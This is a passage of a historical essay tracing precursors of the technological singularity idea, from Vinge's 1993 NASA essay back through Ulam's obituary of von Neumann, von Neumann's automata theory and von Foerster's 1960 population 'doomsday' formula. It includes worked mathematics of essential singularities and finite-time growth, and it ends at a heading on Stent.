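# Precursors of the technological singularity idea, 1958 to 1983

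## The 1993 essay and the works it names

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates minds greater than human and humans can no longer foresee the future. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such minds within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He did not present the idea as his alone. The essay ends with thirty annotated sources, some of which, going back to 1958, contain parts of the idea.

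Vinge's two careers both influenced that list. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he published his first story in 1965 and was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write fiction full time. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set in a galaxy where the minds furthest from the core are almost gods, shared the 1993 Hugo Award for science fiction. Locus' obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credited him with introducing the singularity concept. Vinge was more careful and quoted an earlier use of the word.

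The symposium, Vision-21, met in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers explained that they wanted speculative, long-term ideas and had picked keynote speakers who had contributed to two different fields. The catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), refers to the development of space over the next thousand years, while Vinge's talk was about the next thirty years.

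### What Vinge argued

Everything in the essay turns on superhuman intelligence, meaning intellectual ability well beyond that of any human, whether it belongs to a machine, a network or an altered person. Vinge listed four routes to it:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a computer and its user becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
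- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But all four could fail together if hardware stopped improving. By his own account, the two computer routes and the human-computer link depend on better hardware, and in comments he added in 2003 (published in Vinge 2013, *Technological Singularity*), he conceded that the biological route does too, indirectly.

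Vinge also based his dates on the hardware trend, extending the remarkably steady curve of improvement from previous decades. AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for about thirty years, so he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In the 2003 comments he still thought the range reasonable.

The event would set off a runaway. Minds greater than human would do research faster, and they could create still greater minds in still less time. Vinge compared this to evolution. An animal species mostly adapts at the pace of natural selection, which works by trial in the world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. For humans, the old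 rules would stop applying, perhaps very suddenly.

Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point where we must discard existing models. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) traced the metaphor to mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails, though nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. His argument therefore does not require any curve to reach infinity.

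Vinge also considered that the singularity might never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep it going.

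The objection Vinge came to think strongest concerns software. He proposed a half-joking law that the most a software system can do rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If H is hardware power and E is the effectiveness of the best software, then E = k log H for some constant k. If H doubles every two years, E rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in what the machines can do. Vinge offered no evidence for the law, but it identifies an assumption that hardware trends alone cannot support, namely that people or machines will find ways to turn computing power into intelligence roughly as fast as that power grows.

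Vinge held that if the singularity is possible, nobody could stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else makes the advance first.

### Fast minds, greater minds and amplified ones

Vinge uses "superhuman" in two different senses in the essay. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Strong superhumanity is a difference in quality, and he admitted that it is hard to say what it would be like. He asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight. He complained that most speculation dealt only with the weak kind. The limit on prediction depends heavily on the strong kind, since a human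 who was only faster might still want things that other humans recognise.

Intelligence amplification means raising human (or animal) intelligence with tools, computer links or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. Vinge thought it was very likely an easier approach than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain and engineers could build on those solutions. It was also already under way, though its developers mostly didn't recognize it as intelligence amplification. Among other projects, he proposed allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments to see what they could do that neither could do alone.

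Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. If so, people with computers could already do this by 1993, and no singularity had followed. He therefore can't have meant high test scores by "superhuman intelligence". He described it better in his 2005 notes, as creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans.

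Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer route, but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed that it was. An informal reviewer had told him that it could create a sinister elite, and Vinge added that humans evolved to be competitive over millions of years, a trait that a mind built from scratch might lack.

### The forerunners on the list

The earliest text that Vinge quoted as foresight of the singularity is Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge was pleased to find the word there, but he noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity.

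The British statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966; dated 1965 in Vinge's list) that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway process but had not pursued its worst consequences. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

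Vinge cited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent for the opposite reason. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent predicted that progress would end, and Vinge used the book to illustrate a rich but stagnant world without a singularity. Vinge also pointed to a page where Stent said that the development of transhuman intelligence would invalidate his forecast, though Stent did not expect this to happen.

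In a single sentence, Vinge wrote that recognition of the coming upheaval spread through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and cited the four remaining forerunners. Two date from 1966: his own story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and *The Tale of the Big Computer*, which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén wrote under the name Olof Johannesson and an American publisher reissued in 1969 as *The End of Man?* The other two date from 1983. One is Vinge's January column in the magazine *Omni*, which he called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The other is Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", which Vinge cited because the great changes in it come within hours.

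Vinge's list is thin evidence that recognition spread, because half of the works are his own and none first appeared in the 1970s. Relevant work did appear in that decade. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the discussion site Less Wrong, includes Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a computer program finds out how to improve its own intelligence. Vinge did not cite it. He acknowledged working partly from memory, and under one entry he asked for help in finding a rule of Good's that he recalled hearing about in the 1960s. The list records works Vinge had come across by 1993, not necessarily those that gave him the idea.

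### Four claims under one word

People who use the word "singularity" usually mean several things at once. Vinge links these claims as causes and effects in his essay, but a writer can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

One claim is that change accelerates. In *The Step to Man*, the American scientist John R. Platt (1965) observed that changes had come faster in the previous two decades than ever before, and pointed to supersonic aircraft, nuclear bombs, men in orbit and the spread of television. None of these requires a machine that thinks. Acceleration also does not make the future unpredictable. A quantity that doubles every two years is accelerating, but we can calculate that it will be 1,024 times as large in twenty years. Vinge relied on this kind of predictability when he extrapolated his dates from the growth of computer hardware.

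The limit on prediction is the claim that humans cannot foresee events beyond a certain date. If astronomers discovered an alien ship that would reach Earth in 2060, nobody could say much about 2061, even if technology on Earth had stood still for a century, no machine had ever designed another, and the visitors turned out to want nothing from us. Julius Lukasiewicz came close to this claim in 1974, in a passage that lukeprog quoted. He thought it unlikely that a merely intelligent human could predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, and he left open whether such a device would save humanity or make it redundant.

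Von Neumann himself made a version of the design claim, that machines improve machines. In 1949 lectures quoted in the same timeline, he argued that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata more complex than themselves. He thought the process could become "explosive", but it need not. If each generation of machines adds half the gain of the one before (1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on), the improvement never ends, yet the total never reaches 2. In that case change slows down, anyone can calculate the outcome, and the machines' owners may well stay in charge throughout.

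Displacement is the loss of humanity's leading place to machines or other successors, whether or not humans survive. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted it in 1863, in *Darwin among the Machines*. He wrote that humans were creating their own successors and adding to their powers daily, and that "in the course of ages" humans would find themselves the inferior race. In the lines that lukeprog quoted, people improve the machines, and the change takes ages. Butler was so confident he could see where this led that he called for the destruction of every machine.

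Vinge's essay links four claims through superhuman minds. These minds design their successors, which speeds up change, and the gap between them and human minds leaves humans unable to foresee what comes next and displaces them. A reader can doubt one of these claims and still accept the others. A text that asserts one claim is therefore not evidence that its author accepted the other three, which is easy to forget when an early text uses the word "singularity".

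The idea is older than the word. Butler wrote almost a century before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, and in 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect machines to take control at some stage. The 1958 obituary contains the first known use of "singularity" for a point in human history that technology brings closer.

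## An "essential singularity" in history: Ulam on von Neumann

The phrase that Vinge was pleased to find is part of one sentence in a 49-page obituary of von Neumann by Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician who had worked with him on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. In *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, Ulam told the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota in 1974 that he didn't think von Neumann had known anybody more intimately than him. Few people were better placed to report what von Neumann thought about the future, but Ulam's account of the conversation the phrase comes from is very brief.

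### The sentence and its draft

Ulam's sentence about a singularity appears in a paragraph on taste in mathematics. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards, and he feared that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Ulam quoted him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." Ulam then recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which he wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human affairs "as we know them, could not continue."

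Ulam did not put his account of this conversation in quotation marks, though he used them for other remarks he remembered, such as von Neumann's joke on the next page that modern mathematics can be applied after all. The singularity sentence is therefore Ulam's summary. He did not date the conversation or say which speaker came up with the idea. Vinge introduced the sentence as a paraphrase but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term", which Ulam's text does not establish.

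The evidence is mixed on whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's. In the next paragraph, Ulam wrote that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", and "essential singularity" would fit that habit. But Ulam was also a mathematician writing for mathematicians, and he used such terms freely himself. He used the phrase "history of the race" again 34 pages later, when he described in his own words what von Neumann believed about nuclear energy. At least some of the wording is therefore probably Ulam's, and the word "singularity" may be too.

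The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor, keeps a typed draft of the obituary with the letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged about it. On 30 December 1957, Ulam wrote to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then the Institute's director, that he had composed the draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it. He asked what he should omit or add. The draft already contained the singularity sentence exactly as it was later printed. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January 1958 that Ulam had done a beautiful job and that he would not change a word.

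Ulam revised the article before the journal received it on 8 February, a year to the day after von Neumann's death. He changed the "divination" of new truths that von Neumann admired in other people to "intuition", and added a story about a drive past Civil War battlefields. He left the singularity sentence unchanged, so neither an editor nor Ulam himself added it at a late stage. But he first wrote it down quickly and from memory, at least ten months after von Neumann's death. Oppenheimer complimented the article as a whole, which does not confirm that the conversation took place as Ulam described it.

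### What the term means in mathematics

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in complex analysis, the study of functions whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. Complex numbers have a real and an imaginary part, so they fill a plane instead of a line, and one can approach a point from any direction. An isolated singularity is a point where a function breaks down even though the function is smooth everywhere around that point. Mathematicians classify these points by how the function behaves as its input approaches them.

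The mildest kind is a removable singularity. The function sin(z)/z has one at z = 0, where the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The function's values approach 1 as z approaches 0 from any direction, so defining it to be 1 at that point removes the singularity.

A function grows without limit as z approaches a pole from any direction. For example, 1/z has a pole at zero, and its size is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 100 at a distance of 0.01. This growth is infinite but orderly, because we know its exact rate and can cancel it by multiplying by z.

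An essential singularity is neither of these. The standard example is e^(1/z) near zero, where the result depends on the direction of approach:

| Direction of approach | Value at distance 0.1 | Value at distance 0.01 | Behaviour closer in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the positive numbers | about 22,026 | about 2.7 × 10^43 | grows without limit |
| Along the negative numbers | about 0.000045 | about 3.7 × 10^−44 | shrinks to zero |
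| Along the imaginary axis | a complex number of size 1 | a complex number of size 1 | circles forever without settling |

Multiplying e^(1/z) by a power of z does not remove the singularity at 0. Its series, e^(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …, has infinitely many terms with z in the denominator, whereas the series at a pole has only finitely many. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is 0. The function equals 1, for instance, at points about 0.159, 0.080 and 0.053 from the centre, and at infinitely many others that get ever closer to it.

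This is why extrapolation fails at an essential singularity. Near a removable singularity, a function's values approach a single number. Near a pole, their magnitude grows toward infinity at a known rate. Near an essential singularity, one can find values to support almost any answer.

One page after the singularity sentence, Ulam used a second term from complex analysis. He wrote that von Neumann's encyclopedic knowledge of history shaped his views of future events through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function step by step from a small region where we know it to a larger one, and the values in the small region completely fix the values wherever the extension can reach. Ulam wrote "analytic prolongation" in the draft, then changed it to the usual English term. This change suggests that he had the technical meaning in mind.

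The two terms fit together well because a forecaster extends the known past into the future, and a singularity is where this stops working. But Ulam did not connect the remarks himself, and his examples of von Neumann's forecasting are more ordinary. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it. Ulam blamed that error on too rational a view of historical events, possibly the result of an overly formal approach from game theory, rather than on a singularity.

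The metaphor also breaks down because we can go around an isolated singularity in the complex plane, whereas history moves in only one direction. Suppose we know e^(1/z) only near z = −1. As the metaphor requires, a power series centred there cannot take us past zero. But we can extend the function in small steps along a path around zero and find its exact values on the other side.

On a single line, however, much of what makes the singularity "essential" disappears. As z approaches zero through the negative numbers, e^(1/z) flattens out towards zero, with no sign of the enormous values on the other side. This illustrates an unforeseeable break well, but accelerating progress poorly. If z approaches through the positive numbers instead, the curve shoots upwards, much like a pole or the growth equations that reach infinity on a definite date. The disagreement between directions that distinguishes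 an essential singularity from a pole is visible only off the line.

The metaphor therefore implies that past trends do not determine a single outcome at the point. It includes no date and no quantity that becomes infinite. Ulam wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching such a point. In plain words, he wrote that human affairs could not continue as they are, which is different from saying that nobody could foresee them. People can sometimes predict accurately that a way of life will end and what will replace it. Only the mathematical term implies a limit on prediction, so if Ulam chose that term, that limit may be his contribution and not von Neumann's.

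### Ordinary progress on a finite globe

Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. The best evidence for this is von Neumann's (1955) *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* published that June, while he served on the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to The Free Press, the magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and most of them were cheerful about it. Von Neumann was the exception, and described a crisis that he expected to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by that date.

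Von Neumann's explanation starts with industry, which since the eighteenth century had gained cheaper energy, easier controls and faster communications, each making the others more effective. He argued that people mostly used the added speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most processes. Businesses and states therefore spread over more of the earth. This expansion had worked as a safety mechanism by providing an outlet for the tensions that technology created. But the earth has a fixed size, and by 1955 expansion had reached that limit or was close to it.

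The danger was clearest in war, where von Neumann expected existing nations soon to be as unstable as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He also thought energy might be as free as air within a few decades. People might control the climate too, for example by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice to make it absorb more sunlight and melt. He estimated that this would cost about as much as building a railway system. He expected the same knowledge to make new kinds of warfare possible, and thought the problems of 1955 might look simple once people could control the climate.

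Like Ulam's sentence, the article describes accelerating technology and a limit on prediction. Von Neumann thought the acceleration would make existing institutions unworkable, and he wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end. Even smaller technical changes, he wrote, transform politics and society in ways that are "not a priori predictable", and most early guesses about them are wrong. His argument does not depend on superhuman intelligence. Decades before Vinge, he also argued that bans would fail, because the parts of science and technology are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technical progress would be enough.

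Ulam's obituary supports the same reading. He wrote that von Neumann strongly believed nuclear energy would change human society more profoundly than any earlier technological discovery, and that as a very young man he had believed it would become available and change the order of human activities during his lifetime. Von Neumann could therefore easily have talked about a break in human history without having thinking machines in mind.

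Ulam linked the singularity to technical progress and changes in how people live, which fits a gradual transformation better than a single catastrophe. Von Neumann's fear of an early war could also be part of the explanation, since a nuclear war could keep human affairs from going on as before, but Ulam described that fear separately, on the following page.

Von Neumann's *Fortune* article ends more hopefully than Ulam's sentence. He wrote that the human species seems to have an inborn ability to come through such tests, "after varying amounts of trouble", and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because Ulam's qualification "as we know them" leaves room for human affairs to continue in a different form, and von Neumann did call for new political forms. But in 1955 he expected people to adjust through a long series of small,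 correct decisions, which is a much milder prospect than the one Ulam described.

The article also shows how far von Neumann was from Vinge's argument at that time. In his account, human reaction times still set the pace. Vinge's runaway begins when they no longer do, because minds faster and better than ours take over research. Von Neumann knew how quickly computers were improving. In another article from about the same time, *Defense in Atomic War*, he estimated that their capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which comes to about a thousandfold in ten years. The use he discussed there was ballistics. In *Fortune* he expected computers to control factories and help with economic planning, but he did not suggest that they would think for themselves or design other computers.

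### Machines that build more complicated machines

Another part of von Neumann's work comes much closer to Vinge's. In the late 1940s he began to develop a theory of automata, which are machines described abstractly by their parts and rules. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted general principles for designing immensely complex machines that could tackle pressing problems in science and engineering, and he looked to biology for inspiration. His claim about the critical size of automata is part of this theory.

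In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann presented the claim as the solution to a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and seemingly has to be, because to make machine B, machine A needs a full description of B as well as rules for assembling it. By this reasoning, every generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce others as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced far more complicated ones.

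Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved a machine's tasks can be, not how intricate the machine looks. He thought both intuitions were right, the first below the critical size and the second above it. He guessed that this size is in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. Even above it, the process "can become explosive" only if someone arranges it properly.

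He then sketched a machine that would escape the first intuition. It floats among loose parts, such as rigid girders, "muscles" that contract and organs that join or cut, and has three components:

- A builder, A, reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from the loose parts.
- A copier, B, duplicates descriptions.
- A controller, C, has B copy the description and A build the machine, then attaches the spare copy to the new machine and sets it free.

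If we give this machine a description of A + B + C, it builds another A + B + C and passes on the description, so it has reproduced itself. If the description also includes another device D, the offspring will be A + B + C + D, which is more complicated than its parent and can reproduce in turn. A random change to the description of D will pass to later generations, as a mutation does in biology, but one to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile.

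This answers the question of whether a machine can make something more complicated than itself, but it does not make the machine intelligent. None of the three components invents anything, so the plan for D has to come from a person or a lucky accident. In Good's later argument, by contrast, the machine's own intelligence produces the better design. Von Neumann's "explosive" process is closer to evolution, which can be extremely slow.

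Von Neumann was also careful about how much he had shown. He told his audience that all of this would remain vague until someone had defined complication correctly. In a manuscript he began in 1952 and never finished, he said he would prove that automata can build other automata and reproduce themselves. He was less confident about whether they can evolve into more efficient ones, and he wrote that a positive answer would have limited value while the meaning of "efficiency" was so unclear.

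The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch went a little further in 1952. He described von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and added that, because such a machine could learn, it could make others "better adapted to its environment". Improvement through learning does not depend on accidents, which brings the idea closer to machines that deliberately improve machines. But McCulloch was writing about adaptation and did not predict minds greater than human or a break in history.

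Ulam knew this work well, having suggested the grid of identical cells that von Neumann adopted in place of the floating parts. In his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam refers readers to a companion article by the American mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon for an account of the theory. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) explains the critical size and the possibility that successive generations of automata could adapt better to their environment. In the 1974 conversation with Rota, Ulam named the speculations on automata and the brain among von Neumann's most important work.

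If von Neumann had said that self-improving machines would bring about the singularity, Ulam would have understood him and had good reason to record it. But when Ulam discussed automata in the obituary, he wrote about the hope of describing organisms and the nervous system mathematically, and did not mention accelerating progress or the singularity. The omission doesn't prove that von Neumann never made the connection, because Ulam reduced a whole conversation to one sentence and so left out nearly everything. Still, the case that von Neumann had thinking machines in mind depends on his having held the ideas of self-improving machines and accelerating progress separately. The word "explosive" connects the two ideas only weakly. Von Neumann used it in 1949 for machines that build machines and in 1955 for progress in automatic control and communication, but it was a natural word for anyone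 who worked on bombs.

Vinge's reading is therefore more likely. It fits the subject Ulam named, and it matches an article von Neumann published in *Fortune* less than two years before he died. Machines may well have come up in the conversation, since automation was among the changes he discussed in the article. But there is no good evidence that he expected machines to become more intelligent than people, or that he connected his theory of automata with the end of human affairs as we know them.

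## Growth that runs to infinity and progress that stops

Von Neumann expected accelerating technology on a finite globe to cause a crisis, even without superhuman minds. The effect of acceleration alone depends on its kind. Some quantities speed up forever without becoming infinite at any date, while others have a finite-time singularity, a date at which their growth equation gives an infinite value. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated such a date for the world's population, in November 2026. In 1969, Gunther Stent examined accelerating progress and concluded that it would soon stop.

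### Three kinds of growth

Let x be something that grows, such as a population, and suppose that its speed of growth depends only on its present size:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here k is a positive constant, and the exponent p determines how steeply growth increases with population. Doubling the population doubles the number of people added each year if p = 1 and quadruples it if p = 2.

For any p other than 1, dividing by x^p and integrating gives

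x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t

where x₀ is the size at the start. If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises forever and x grows like a power of time, which is slower than exponential. With p = 1/2, for example, x = (√x₀ + kt/2)². The yearly additions still get bigger, but the percentage growth rate falls.

If p = 1, integration gives the exponential x = x₀·e^(kt) instead, and the percentage growth rate never changes.

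If p is above 1, the same solution is easier to read as

1/x^(p−1) = 1/x₀^(p−1) − (p−1)·k·t

The right-hand side now falls steadily and reaches zero at the time

t* = 1 / ((p−1)·k·x₀^(p−1))

If x grows according to dx/dt = k·x^p, with p greater than 1, it becomes infinite in a finite time. That time is 1/((p − 1)·r), where r is the initial growth rate, k·x₀^(p−1), and x₀ is the starting value of x. With p = 2 and initial growth of 2% a year, x becomes infinite after 50 years.

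The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at 2% a year at first.

| Exponent | Formula | After 25 years | After 49 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | (1 + 0.01t)² | 1.56 | 2.22 | 4 |
| p = 1 | e^(0.02t) | 1.65 | 2.66 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 1/(1 − t/50) | 2 | 50 | none (infinite at 50 years) |

Doubling times explain the difference. The exponential doubles every 34.7 years, so it never reaches infinity. With p = 2, the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, which adds up to 50 years for infinitely many doublings. Any exponent above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, though the date may be remote. With p = 1.01 and the same initial growth rate of 2%, it is 5,000 years away.

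Exponential growth has no singular point, because its value is finite at every date. Moving forward by one doubling time gives the same curve at twice the scale, so the sharp bend in many charts of exponential growth depends only on the choice of axes. Vinge's trend in computer hardware was exponential, so he could get a date for superhuman intelligence from it only by also guessing how much hardware a mind needs.

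With p = 2, the singular point is a pole, not the "essential singularity" of Ulam's sentence.

### The population due to become infinite in 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they can communicate and form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity as a whole plays against nature like a single player. More people would then make growth faster. In their equation, the growth rate per person rises with a power of the population, so total growth is proportional to the population raised to a power p greater than 1.

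They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, going back to the time of Christ, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79×10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to p ≈ 2.01. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7% on average, and the authors put the uncertainty in the date at 5.5 years either way, so the exact day had no scientific significance. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

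The authors were confident in the formula partly because earlier versions of it would have given similar dates. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the formula also gives the absurd result that the first human lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The authors pointed this out, and noted that their assumption about communication loses some of its meaning that far back.

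It is hard to say how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented him as the latest person to predict human extinction. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted to joking in print. His papers show that a draft had humanity "choke" to death, and that the authors changed this to the funnier "squeezed". When *Science* sent him a letter about the article, he wrote a fierce rebuttal, then learned that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry. But he was serious in arguing that people should limit births deliberately.

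### When the formula failed

We can test the formula against the dates when the world's population reached each new billion. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists these dates up to 1999. In the table, the formula's values are for the start of each year, and the growth rates are yearly averages since the date in the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
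|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 6.6% | 1.2% |

By 2023 the formula gives about 47 billion people, while the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used put the population at 8.06 billion.

Actual growth rates diverged from the formula's long before the population totals did. Until 1974, the population grew faster than the formula predicted and built up a lead of almost half a billion people. Growth then slowed, while the formula predicted that it would keep speeding up, but the lead hid this difference for about twenty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. That is true of the totals, but growth was already slowing by then.

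This is also why people give different dates for the failure. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but IBTimes UK says it fell behind from about 1993. Both dates are close to the point where the two totals cross. The trouble could have been seen earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1% in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s. According to the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, he said in an interview that von Foerster's picture had been right just as it stopped being right.

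The reason for the failure is clearer in a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Johansen and Sornette set it out in three steps:

- Output per person stays at the subsistence level, because any gain in output leads to more people instead of richer ones.
- Output depends on the number of workers and on technology, so the population can grow only as technology improves.
- Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas.

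Together these steps make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size. This is the case p = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve. But p stays at 2 only while all three steps hold, and in the twentieth century the first stopped holding as people became much richer and had fewer children. A larger population could still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer led to a proportionally larger population.

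Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population constant. They estimated that in 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate has since fallen without a worldwide peoplo-stat, and according to IBTimes UK it is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

Some reports on the anniversary misdescribed the forecast. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) attributed it to an assumption of exponential growth, but only faster-than-exponential growth could reach infinity in a finite time. If 3 billion people had multiplied exponentially at 2% a year from 1960, there would have been about 11 billion in November 2026. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion, so that would have been an ordinary forecasting error.

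### A later date and a softer singularity

In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette revived the idea with more data. They studied the world's population from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output over about the same period, and several stock indices. All of these had grown faster than exponentially, and the physicists forecast a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Vinge listed their article in his 2005 notes and commented that it came upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

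Their date depends heavily on the method. A simple power-law curve fitted to the population gave 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches gave 2056, and a second solution of the same equation gave 2079. To test the date's stability, they repeated the fit on shortened versions of the data. The version that ended in 1970 gave a significantly different result, and they based their range on the others. It was the only version without the years in which growth slowed, so their date is partly a product of the slowdown.

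In Johansen and Sornette's view, a singularity in an equation shows that the system is approaching an abrupt change of regime, not that the population will become infinite. Growth in real systems always stays finite. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. The slowdown since 1970 would then be a sign that humanity had entered the transition.

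This interpretation is hard to test because faster growth counted as evidence for the singularity before 1970, and slower growth also counted afterwards. Their stock market forecast was easier to test. They used the equation to predict a Dow Jones index of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020, but the index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. They had warned that such extrapolations become unreliable near the singularity.

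Yakovenko found a better way to see where faster-than-exponential growth begins and ends, which is to plot 1/N, where N is the population. If a population follows the p = 2 curve, 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the data lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. Before 1700 they follow a much slower curve, so von Foerster's group had fitted a single law to two thousand years that included at least two different periods. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

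He also predicted that the population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The figure reported for 2026 is already higher, at 8.3 billion, although the World Bank series he used runs slightly lower than the United Nations one. Again, a good fit to three centuries of data did not guarantee an accurate forecast a few years ahead.

According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), demographers mostly lost interest in von Foerster's equation once the data clearly diverged from it, from the late 1970s on. He had found an exponent of 0.99, but later researchers found values between 0.7 and 1 depending on the data, so the exponent is probably not a constant of human history.

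### Stent's case that progress limits itself

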